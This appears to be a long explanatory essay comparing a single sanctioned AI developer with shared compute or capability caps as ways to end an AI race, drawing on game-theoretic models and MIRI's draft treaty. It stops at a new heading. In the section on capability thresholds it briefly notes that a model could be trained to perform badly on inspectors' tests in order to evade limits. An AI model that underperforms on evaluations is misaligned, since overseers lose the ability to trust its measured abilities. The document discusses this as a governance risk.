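# Does preventing an AI race require a single developer, or only shared limits on building capability?

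## What is an AI race, and what are the two ways of ending it?

An AI race is a contest in which developers of artificial intelligence go faster, or take less care, than they would if the others held back. These developers are mainly the frontier companies, which build the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and their rivals in China. Governments also have a stake, because they expect advanced AI to bring military and economic strength. Many researchers worry that a developer in a hurry will build a system that nobody can control or that thieves can steal, so they have looked for ways to remove the pressure to rush.

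Their proposals are of two kinds: a shared cap and a single sanctioned project. Under a shared cap, every developer accepts the same limit on building more capable AI and remains a separate organisation. Under a single sanctioned project, only one organisation may build beyond a limit that binds everyone else.

### When competition becomes a race

A company can have competitors without racing them. Suppose it plans six months of safety tests before training its next model, just as it would if it had no rivals. It starts racing if it cuts the tests to six weeks because a rival is about to release something better. The definition depends on what the company would have done had the rival held back, which nobody can observe.

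Competition can also make developers more careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do). It lists some ways this happens: rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and make safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. The last condition is hard to meet, because customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice but can hardly notice that its developer skipped a test for a danger that hasn't shown up yet. The note leaves open whether these "races to the top" outweigh the races to the bottom.

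Some of the most direct evidence that frontier companies do race, in the sense defined here, comes from people who work at them. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories say that no lab can ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing development was in everyone's interest. This is testimony of the right kind, since it amounts to saying "we would go slower if they did". It is also cheap: a company gives up nothing by saying so. (The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is one model of the situation among several, and perhaps not the best one.)

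A developer can slow down by itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, describes two ways to do this. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead, using the spare time for safety work without falling behind, or a developer can drop out and accept that it will fall behind. Both options are attractive because nobody else has to agree. But burning a lead gives a developer only as much time as the lead is long, and after one developer drops out, those who remain pose the same danger as before. These limits explain the interest in arrangements that bind several developers.

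### Companies, states and teams

People use the phrase "AI race" for at least three different contests, and the contests differ in who could stop them.

Companies in the same country share a government that can pass laws, send inspectors and impose fines. When the law requires a company to take more care, the company knows that its domestic rivals must do the same. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation at this level, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms, because solving coordination problems that private actors won't solve themselves is one of a state's ordinary jobs. Forethought also judges it "pretty feasible" to regulate away the bad effects of racing between Western projects.

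States have no authority above them with a national government's power to compel, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be wise, even if it made AI safer. States do have treaties, inspection bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls, and he thinks all of these could help. A country far ahead can pause later, as Forethought argues, so it has less reason to hurry now than a country whose rival is close behind. Competition between states also affects competition between companies. Axios reports a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead, which makes it harder to win support for restraint at home.

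Teams inside one organisation can also race. Forethought briefly remarks that some racing could continue between teams within a merged project. For example, if two groups want the same chips for their next experiment, and whichever shows results first will get them, each has a motive to leave out a check. This is probably the mildest of the three contests, because a director can end it with an order, which no rival company or foreign state would obey. But merging companies doesn't remove this kind of race and may well create it, since former rivals become departments of one organisation.

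Ending one race can therefore intensify another. If all Western developers merged, they would stop racing each other, but China's government might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up their work.

### Training compute, FLOP and thresholds

Any limit on building AI needs a quantity to limit. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts the many internal numbers of a model, step by step, until the model performs well, and every step takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one sum or product of two numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. (Chip makers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed. Training compute is a total.)

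The figure 10²⁶ FLOP, or floating-point operations, recurs in AI law. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the chips average 40 per cent of their peak, 30,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ in a little over three months. The largest data centre listed in *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the research institute Epoch AI, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and would need about two days on the same assumption. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

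Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Others may have been larger, since the leading companies mostly keep their figures secret. Outside estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, according to Hannah Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), so an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. For almost every leading model of the past year, researchers have no estimate at all.

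On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish partly disclosed how much compute the company uses to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) includes the statement, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter on that post thinks the company's largest models probably used more. For one of them, Claude Mythos, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, as quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

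Some frontier models of 2026 took less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. McCandlish attributes this mainly to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. As methods improve, a fixed limit in FLOP therefore allows developers to train more capable models. Training compute also usually refers only to the run that produces the model and excludes earlier trial runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting a great deal of computing power into such experiments.

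A threshold is the point at which a rule starts to apply. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for 10²⁵ in the regulation of large developers. Crossing these thresholds is allowed, but it triggers duties such as assessing and reporting risks. A compute cap would instead set an amount of compute that no developer may exceed. Lawmakers could also set a capability threshold, which defines the limit by something a model can do, such as automating AI research. Or they could set a pace limit, which restricts how fast capability may grow, for instance by requiring a wait between finishing one model and using it to build the next.

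### One limit for everybody, or one exemption

The simplest shared cap is a single limit that no developer may exceed. Developers can build up to it and still compete on price, products and customers. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to this. According to the summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), labs would each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would commit not to exceed a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Each lab would make this commitment for itself, and the summary includes no way to enforce it.

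The same idea can apply between states. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *Plan A*, which Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes as essentially an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier development, so that both could take the time they need to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Each country would see the other's research, and they would negotiate bans on whatever looked dangerous. Developers in both countries would continue working under these shared rules.

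The other remedy, in its simplest form, is to allow one developer and ban the rest. MAGIC, a 2023 proposal, would for example give a multinational consortium the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI. The merger and the ban are separate measures. If five companies merge, others can still start a new one unless a ban prevents it. The ban is what gives the merged project a development monopoly, meaning that it is the only organisation allowed to continue. A monopoly of this kind therefore includes a cap on capability that exempts one developer. Both remedies need a limit and someone to enforce it, but their supporters disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to exceed it.

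The term "single developer" also needs a geographic scope. If a project is the only one in the United States but one of two in the world, its monopoly ends the race between American companies without changing the race between states.

### Building, permitting and using

People arguing about who should control AI often confuse three powers: building it, permitting others to build it, and deciding how people use it.

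Aviation keeps them fairly well apart. Boeing builds an airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides whether the new type is safe enough to carry passengers, and airlines decide where to fly it. The regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground without ever having built one. Carlsmith has something similar in mind for AI when he takes commercial flight and nuclear power as his comparisons: where a company's work might put everyone's life at risk, it would be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party had certified that the work met clear safety standards. An authority like this, which rules on the next step and builds no frontier AI itself, is an approval body. (Whether anybody yet knows how to certify a frontier model is another matter.)

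An approval body would still be powerful. It could favour one applicant and delay another, and a government that controlled it would have power over every developer. But unlike a body that builds AI itself, it would not have a more capable model of its own.

Building AI can also be separated from using it. Forethought imagines a single project whose models many companies may adapt and sell access to, which would mean one builder and a competitive market in use. Such a market would be harder to keep open. Competing developers sell access to their best systems because rivals would otherwise take their customers. A monopolist has no such rivals, so access would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than competitive pressure.

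### What to ask of an arrangement

Given this definition of a race, the first question about any arrangement is whether it removes the reason to race. A developer that knows a rival cannot go past a certain point may still gain by hurrying or skipping a test if the limit covers only part of what makes models capable. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan warns that limiting only the first stage of training could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for success, which has its own safety risks. A monopoly can also leave a reason to race if it doesn't include a foreign rival.

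How a limit is enforced also depends on what it restricts and whom it is enforced against. Enforcing a ceiling on training compute means finding out who has large numbers of chips and what they do with them, whereas a ceiling on capability requires testing the models themselves. The target may be a company that has accepted the rule but is tempted to go slightly over the limit, or a company or state that never joined or breaks the rule in secret. A court can compel a company in California but not a laboratory run by a foreign army. Under a shared cap, inspectors have to watch every developer near the limit. A monopoly requires them to keep all other developers below the limit, and someone also has to watch the one project allowed to exceed it.

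Finally, whether the race stops is a separate question from who ends up with the power to build, the power to permit and the power over use. An arrangement could remove every reason to hurry and still put all three powers in the same few hands, and another could spread them widely while developers kept racing.

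## Do developers race because there are several of them?

The case for a development monopoly assumes that the fewer developers there are, the less each has to fear from a rival and the more care it can take. Several formal models of AI races test this assumption. In most of them, extra competitors add danger, but the models also include ways to end the race without changing the number of competitors.

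### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

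Since safety can never lower a team's score by more than one point, μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution helps a team very little. If μ is ½, even the weakest team can beat the most skilled one if it is reckless and the other is careful.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

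Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. (This is less odd than it sounds, since a company can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is.) If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting where gain and cost are equal:

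s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en.

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and full enmity, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

This supports the premise. But the number of teams, n, appears in the formula only multiplied by their enmity, e, so halving the enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams. Four bitter enemies face a 75 per cent chance of disaster (again with μ = 1). The chance falls to 50 per cent if they merge into two teams, or if all four stay separate and their enmity is halved. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, but they also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, and making agreements that move the teams away from the equilibrium altogether. A shared cap would be an agreement of this kind.

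In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only disadvantage of precautions is a worse position against competitors. The result therefore supports monopoly less than it seems to, since a real monopolist might still have impatient investors, a government in a hurry or a rival abroad.

Even within the model, adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At enmity ½ and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. At μ = 1, where recklessness does more to help a team win, the same change raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. Someone who expects powerful AI to go to whoever cuts the most corners should therefore worry more about the number of teams than someone who expects it to go to the most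 skilled.

### What happens when rivals can see each other

The most awkward result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns information. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk at all when nobody knows anyone's capability. The risk is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everything. In the last case the leader can see how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 it sets safety at 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. (The ordering isn't universal: when both enmity and μ are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is never worse than either.)

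A shared cap could create this problem too, because checking that developers keep to the limit may reveal who is ahead and by how much. But the teams in this model choose once, simultaneously, and can't respond to what rivals do. They also learn how capable a rival is, whereas inspectors would mainly report whether a rival is complying. Competitors would learn much less from a report that a company is under the limit than from its exact position.

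When developers can respond to each other, openness tends to help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. Once the more advanced firm develops beyond what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

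The outcome then depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens a firm that races. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and racing at full speed regardless is not. Between these values, the same two firms with the same technology may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. With g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, for example, this range runs from 0.5 to 1.

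Fudenberg and Koh's formulas allow a comparison with a monopoly, though they don't make it themselves. If the hazard is constant above the safe level, a lone firm would hold back only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. So across the middle band, two firms can keep to a safe pace where a lone firm would not. The lone firm keeps all the profit from its progress, while two firms advancing together partly cancel each other's gains and so give up less by waiting. This result depends heavily on the assumed profits, and a merged company might well behave differently. Still, it shows that having more developers doesn't always lead to more racing.

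The same paper then assumes that firms can hide their newest models for a time before deploying them. A firm that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead before its rival can react. With g = ½, six months of secrecy would give it a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. For intermediate hazards, mutual restraint collapses if the delay is longer than a certain maximum, so here firms' ignorance of each other's progress makes the race worse.

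*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that firms can only stop for good and that the danger comes from developing AI rather than from having it. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, both go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to advance no further. If a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same proportion at every stage, these two limits are the same, so two firms stop exactly where a monopolist would.

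Those are strong conditions. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news doesn't always help. A firm that only half trusts its rival may prefer to let the rival stop first, and quick detection reduces the downside of waiting. In *Racing to Ruin*, increasing transparency can therefore eliminate an early stop at first, then restore it once news travels fast enough.

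*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence, from a simplified race in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Volunteers' behavior in a game is weak evidence of how the head of an AI company would act with billions of dollars at stake. But the result fits the view that the gap between rivals matters as well as their number, and it gives inspectors a reason not to publish a ranking of developers.

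### Fewer laboratories or a common rule

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it dropped out, and staying in gives it a chance of winning.

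The model's policy implications go beyond merging developers. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk on one side of the critical number and lower it on the other. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, explains that firms with few rivals may spend extra resources partly on safety. Restricting their computing power could then increase the risk. (A compute cap that applied only to training might avoid this, since developers could still use their spare chips for safety research.) The model also gives a reason to add a developer, because a public project that put safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious.

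The nearest thing to a direct comparison between a shared cap and a smaller field comes from an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that decide how much of their compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all, and the one that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The amount it demands is

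Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ the advantage of arriving early and π the prize's share of the industry's value. For three laboratories Gan's figures give about 8.3 per cent a month, of which 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all of them, the contest drops out and the demand falls to r, or 0.25 per cent.

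| Arrangement in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes the 75 per cent figure, which he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so only the comparisons are informative. When he assumes 25 per cent instead, the unlimited common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent.

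In this model, going from three laboratories to two helps a lot, and a common rule that can delay AI by at most a year helps only slightly more. Most of the common rule's benefit comes from waiting for years, so a weak shared cap might achieve no more than reducing the number of competitors. The model removes a laboratory's chips along with the laboratory, whereas a merged company would keep them, so the two-laboratory case does not represent a merger.

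If N is 1, the formula also gives r. A lone laboratory would therefore demand exactly what the common rule demands, so a monopoly and a shared cap have the same effect on the incentive to hurry. Gan finds another remedy that needs neither. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies keep some research private and publish the rest late, and foreign rivals would read it too, but the result shows that several laboratories need not race. Restraint by one laboratory works much less well. If only one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the others slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

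### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals can restrain themselves without a merger or an enforcer depends on the kind of game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute this view of the AI race to advocates of racing and reject it. In their illustration of it, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

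The stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, and the hare if not. Neither has a reason to switch once both are hunting the stag, but the same is true if both are hunting hares.

Carlsmith argues that AI may be closer to a stag hunt, and gives some illustrative figures for two countries. Country A believes that extinction has a 50 per cent chance if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose A values a world order under its own leadership at 1, one under its rival's at t, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that mutual restraint leads to an order halfway between, worth (1 + t)/2. Then A can expect:

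- 0.9 × (1 + t)/2 if neither rushes
- 0.5 if A rushes alone
- 0.4t if the rival rushes alone
- 0.25 + 0.2t if both rush and each is equally likely to be first

If the rival holds back, A does better to hold back too whenever 0.45(1 + t) is greater than 0.5, that is, when t exceeds about 0.11. A can think poorly of its rival and still meet this condition, as long as it values a world led by the rival at more than about a ninth of a world led by itself. If the rival rushes, A does better to rush as well for every t up to 1. So the countries are in a stag hunt when t is above 0.11 and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is below.

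The result is sensitive to the 10 per cent chance of extinction under restraint. If that chance were 20 per cent, t would have to exceed 0.25. The result also depends on each country thinking itself the more careful one. If both agreed that A was safer, its rival could expect only 0.4 from rushing alone, less than the 0.45 it gets from restraint even at t = 0, so it would have no temptation to cheat. Both countries are tempted only when each believes the other is more dangerous, and at least one of them must be wrong about that.

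Now take the worst case, t = 0, where A regards a world led by its rival as no better than extinction. Restraint is worth 0.45 and rushing alone 0.5, so A will rush if nothing stops it. Suppose inspectors have a chance p of catching the rush and stopping it, which returns both countries to the restrained outcome and costs A a penalty F. Rushing is then worth p(0.45 − F) + 0.5(1 − p), and this is less than 0.45 when

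F > 0.05(1 − p)/p.

If cheating has an even chance of being detected, a penalty of just over 0.05 is enough, which is a tenth of what A hoped to get by rushing. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 0.45, which is as much as restraint is worth. So even here, an arrangement that detects cheating reasonably often needs only to outweigh a small temptation. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) reaches a related conclusion about private developers. He argues that the race stops only if those who cause ruin bear the losses, and he derives how much liability that would take. But the penalty has to come before an extinction, because nobody could collect damages afterwards.

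In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a fuller model of two states to work out when the states face a stag hunt. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, in return for a better chance of winning. The outcome depends mainly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Suppose the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If a loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values they face a stag hunt, and each will pause if it trusts the other to. When the states are unequal, it is also possible that the leader pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

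### Actors who do not believe in the danger

All these calculations assume that the players roughly agree that the danger exists, which is probably their most serious weakness. Carlsmith points out that a player who thinks the risk is imaginary may rush no matter what others do, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down. That is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would at least welcome an enforceable deal.

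In the worked example, restraint is much harder to sustain if country A puts the chance of extinction at zero in every case. Rushing alone is then worth 1 to A and mutual restraint is worth (1 + t)/2, so restraint doesn't hold without a penalty unless A is indifferent to who leads. At t = 0, the penalty needed to deter A is 0.5(1 − p)/p, ten times as much as before. A also gains nothing from a deal, because it expects the same (1 + t)/2 if both countries rush, and it gets the benefits of AI sooner.

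Neither a merger nor a shared cap solves this problem. A sceptical company might refuse a merger just as it would refuse a limit, and someone would then have to compel it. A law can do that within one country, but merging another country's companies doesn't change what its government believes.

The two-country example also leaves out other states and domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues expect a mutual pause to be harder to sustain among more states, and they note that governments also act strategically at home. For example, a president facing an election within four years may prefer a quick success to a policy that would serve the country better over twenty years.

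### Can competition make developers safer?

Forethought describes races to the top, in which competition leads developers to take more care. If competition always reduced care, removing competitors would be attractive even when other remedies were available. Concern for reputation may strengthen races to the top. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, notes that a company that releases a risky model may damage its reputation. Over the long term, this could give it a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition gives it to economise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which is consistent with a race to the top.

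The objection is that customers can't reward companies for precautions they can't see. The 2026 report adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to attribute, and that those that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. It finds little evidence on whether the voluntary measures work over the long term. Reputation gives companies even less reason to prevent the catastrophes that motivate calls for a monopoly. A company can learn from a scandal and win its customers back, but it would have no customers left after a disaster on the scale these models assume.

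That reply doesn't show that a monopolist would be more careful. Without competitors, a company has less reason to hurry, but it also has no rivals scrutinizing it. The 2025 report warns that if critical parts of society come to depend on a few AI companies, those companies might take excessive risks. There also isn't much direct evidence. When the report appeared, studies of how much AI companies invest in safety under different degrees of competition were lacking, so its argument relied on economic theory and on other industries.

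## How would a shared limit on building capability work?

The common rule in Gan's model is a number that every laboratory obeys, but a real rule has to refer to something inspectors can check. People who draft such rules mostly choose between limiting training compute, the general capability of the finished model, and particular abilities such as doing AI research. Their choice affects when a developer finds out that it has reached the limit and how it can get round the rule.

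### Counting compute

A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. So no developer exceeds a compute cap by accident, and an inspector who can see the chips can make the same calculation.

This convenience is the main argument for limiting compute, which even advocates regard as a stand-in for capability. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of stopping short of AGI, Aguirre (2025) calls a compute limit a "somewhat blunt tool". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training according to what the trained system can do, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

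Developers could cheat on the count. Chips run faster with shorter, less exact numbers, and a developer might argue that operations on such numbers should count for less. Scher and colleagues would convert the total to a standard 16-bit format or count every operation equally, whichever gives the higher figure.

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small training run may look harmless, even though the small model picks up much of what the large one learned. Aguirre would therefore count all the computation that could have affected a model's output, including the larger model's training. But he leaves out trial models that people examined and discarded, so a developer could use ten times the capped amount of computation to find the best training method, then apply it in a run just below the cap.

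### Testing for capability

A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, but a developer discovers it has reached the threshold by testing a model that already exists. Aguirre warns that once a company has built a system at great expense, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it. Testing at intervals during training helps, though a model can still cross the threshold between tests.

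A reassuring test result may also be wrong. Scher and colleagues point out that a newly discovered way of prompting an old model could make it do much better. A developer that wants to stay under the threshold can take advantage of this by testing half-heartedly, or it can train the model to do badly on the inspectors' tests. To exceed a capability threshold in secret, a company may only have to avoid testing its model thoroughly, whereas exceeding a compute cap in secret requires it to hide chips or lie about how it uses them.

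A shared limit could take effect when people decide it should, rather than when an AI reaches a set score on a test. In a note on governing an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI would speed up technological development enormously, Forethought proposes that a panel of leading experts declare when the period has begun. The panel would use AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines, so a developer couldn't avoid the pause by doing badly on one test. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for a month after the declaration and to hosting a convention on what to do next. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates.

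In this plan, reaching the threshold starts a negotiation, and the convention would have to agree on any lasting limit. The panel has to declare an explosion before AI is seriously dangerous and before one country has far more power than the rest, but late enough for politicians to believe it. A commenter on the note worries that the panel could declare an explosion because AI had reached some benchmark, even if progress wasn't exploding. Forethought concedes that the plan may fail if the leading country is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

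### Limiting particular abilities

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower limit. It would restrict only training runs that exceed a compute threshold and also aim to build models that can automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Forethought would reserve these runs for an international project, but the same limit could apply to every developer. Companies could still build large models for other purposes, and governments would subsidise the most helpful ones, such as those that forecast events or help negotiators find a deal.

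A shared limit would mainly target AI's ability to do AI research. If AI can do all the work of improving AI, each improvement could speed up the next, so progress may become extremely fast and a small lead could become decisive. If so, limiting this ability would remove much of the incentive to race while leaving most of the industry unrestricted.

Forethought describes two ways to write the rule. The first would require a permit for any run above the compute threshold, and companies would get one if they were trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to work on automating AI research. The second would require no permits but would make it illegal to train a model above the threshold that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Permits are more restrictive but less risky, and they let a developer know whether a run is allowed before spending money on it.

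The obvious difficulty is that "meaningfully" is vague. Forethought replies that financial fraud is illegal even though no law can list every way of committing it. It adds that only a handful of companies could afford such large runs, so inspectors could audit each model several times during training or even work inside the company. But the comparison with fraud seems weak. Fraudsters usually know they are deceiving someone, whereas a company could make a model better at programming for ordinary customers and, as a by-product, make it better at AI research, much of which consists of programming. Programming is also among the most valuable things these companies sell. Forethought also acknowledges that outsiders might add a forbidden ability to a permitted model by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a little extra training.

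### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) Technical Governance Team published the most detailed plan for a shared cap, a complete treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

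The treaty would divide training runs into three bands. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would first have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and the methods would have to be on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if they saw something worrying. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal unless officials made an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

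Existing models could stay in use. Many of them took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers have released some for anyone to download, so a recall would not work. The treaty would forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

To enforce these bands, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, they would have to declare and monitor every site that holds a connected cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The 16-H100 threshold is based on the training limits. On favourable assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so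 someone cheating with one small hidden cluster could reach the monitored band but would struggle to exceed it. Companies would still own their chips and could run existing models on them as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips weren't being used for forbidden training. Otherwise, companies would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

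The most controversial part is a limit on research. Officials could ban or monitor work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, the two countries could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but defend them because AI improves through both more compute and better methods, so if only one were blocked, AI could still improve through the other.

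An Executive Council would govern the treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Scher and colleagues see the veto as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it could also block tighter ones. The head of the technical body could tighten a compute limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries accepted it. If better methods made the old limit too high, a country that benefited from it could keep it in place.

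A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against it.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting the halt open, but suggest years of demonstrated success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, agreement among experts that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also mention a globally monitored AI development project. That last condition matters for the choice between a shared cap and a single developer, because a cap that binds everyone could later be lifted for one project.

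Neither government is close to accepting any of this. MIRI suggests they could start with smaller steps, such as tracking chips within their own borders and then notifying each other of large training runs, and negotiate limits only later.

### The same number with different rules

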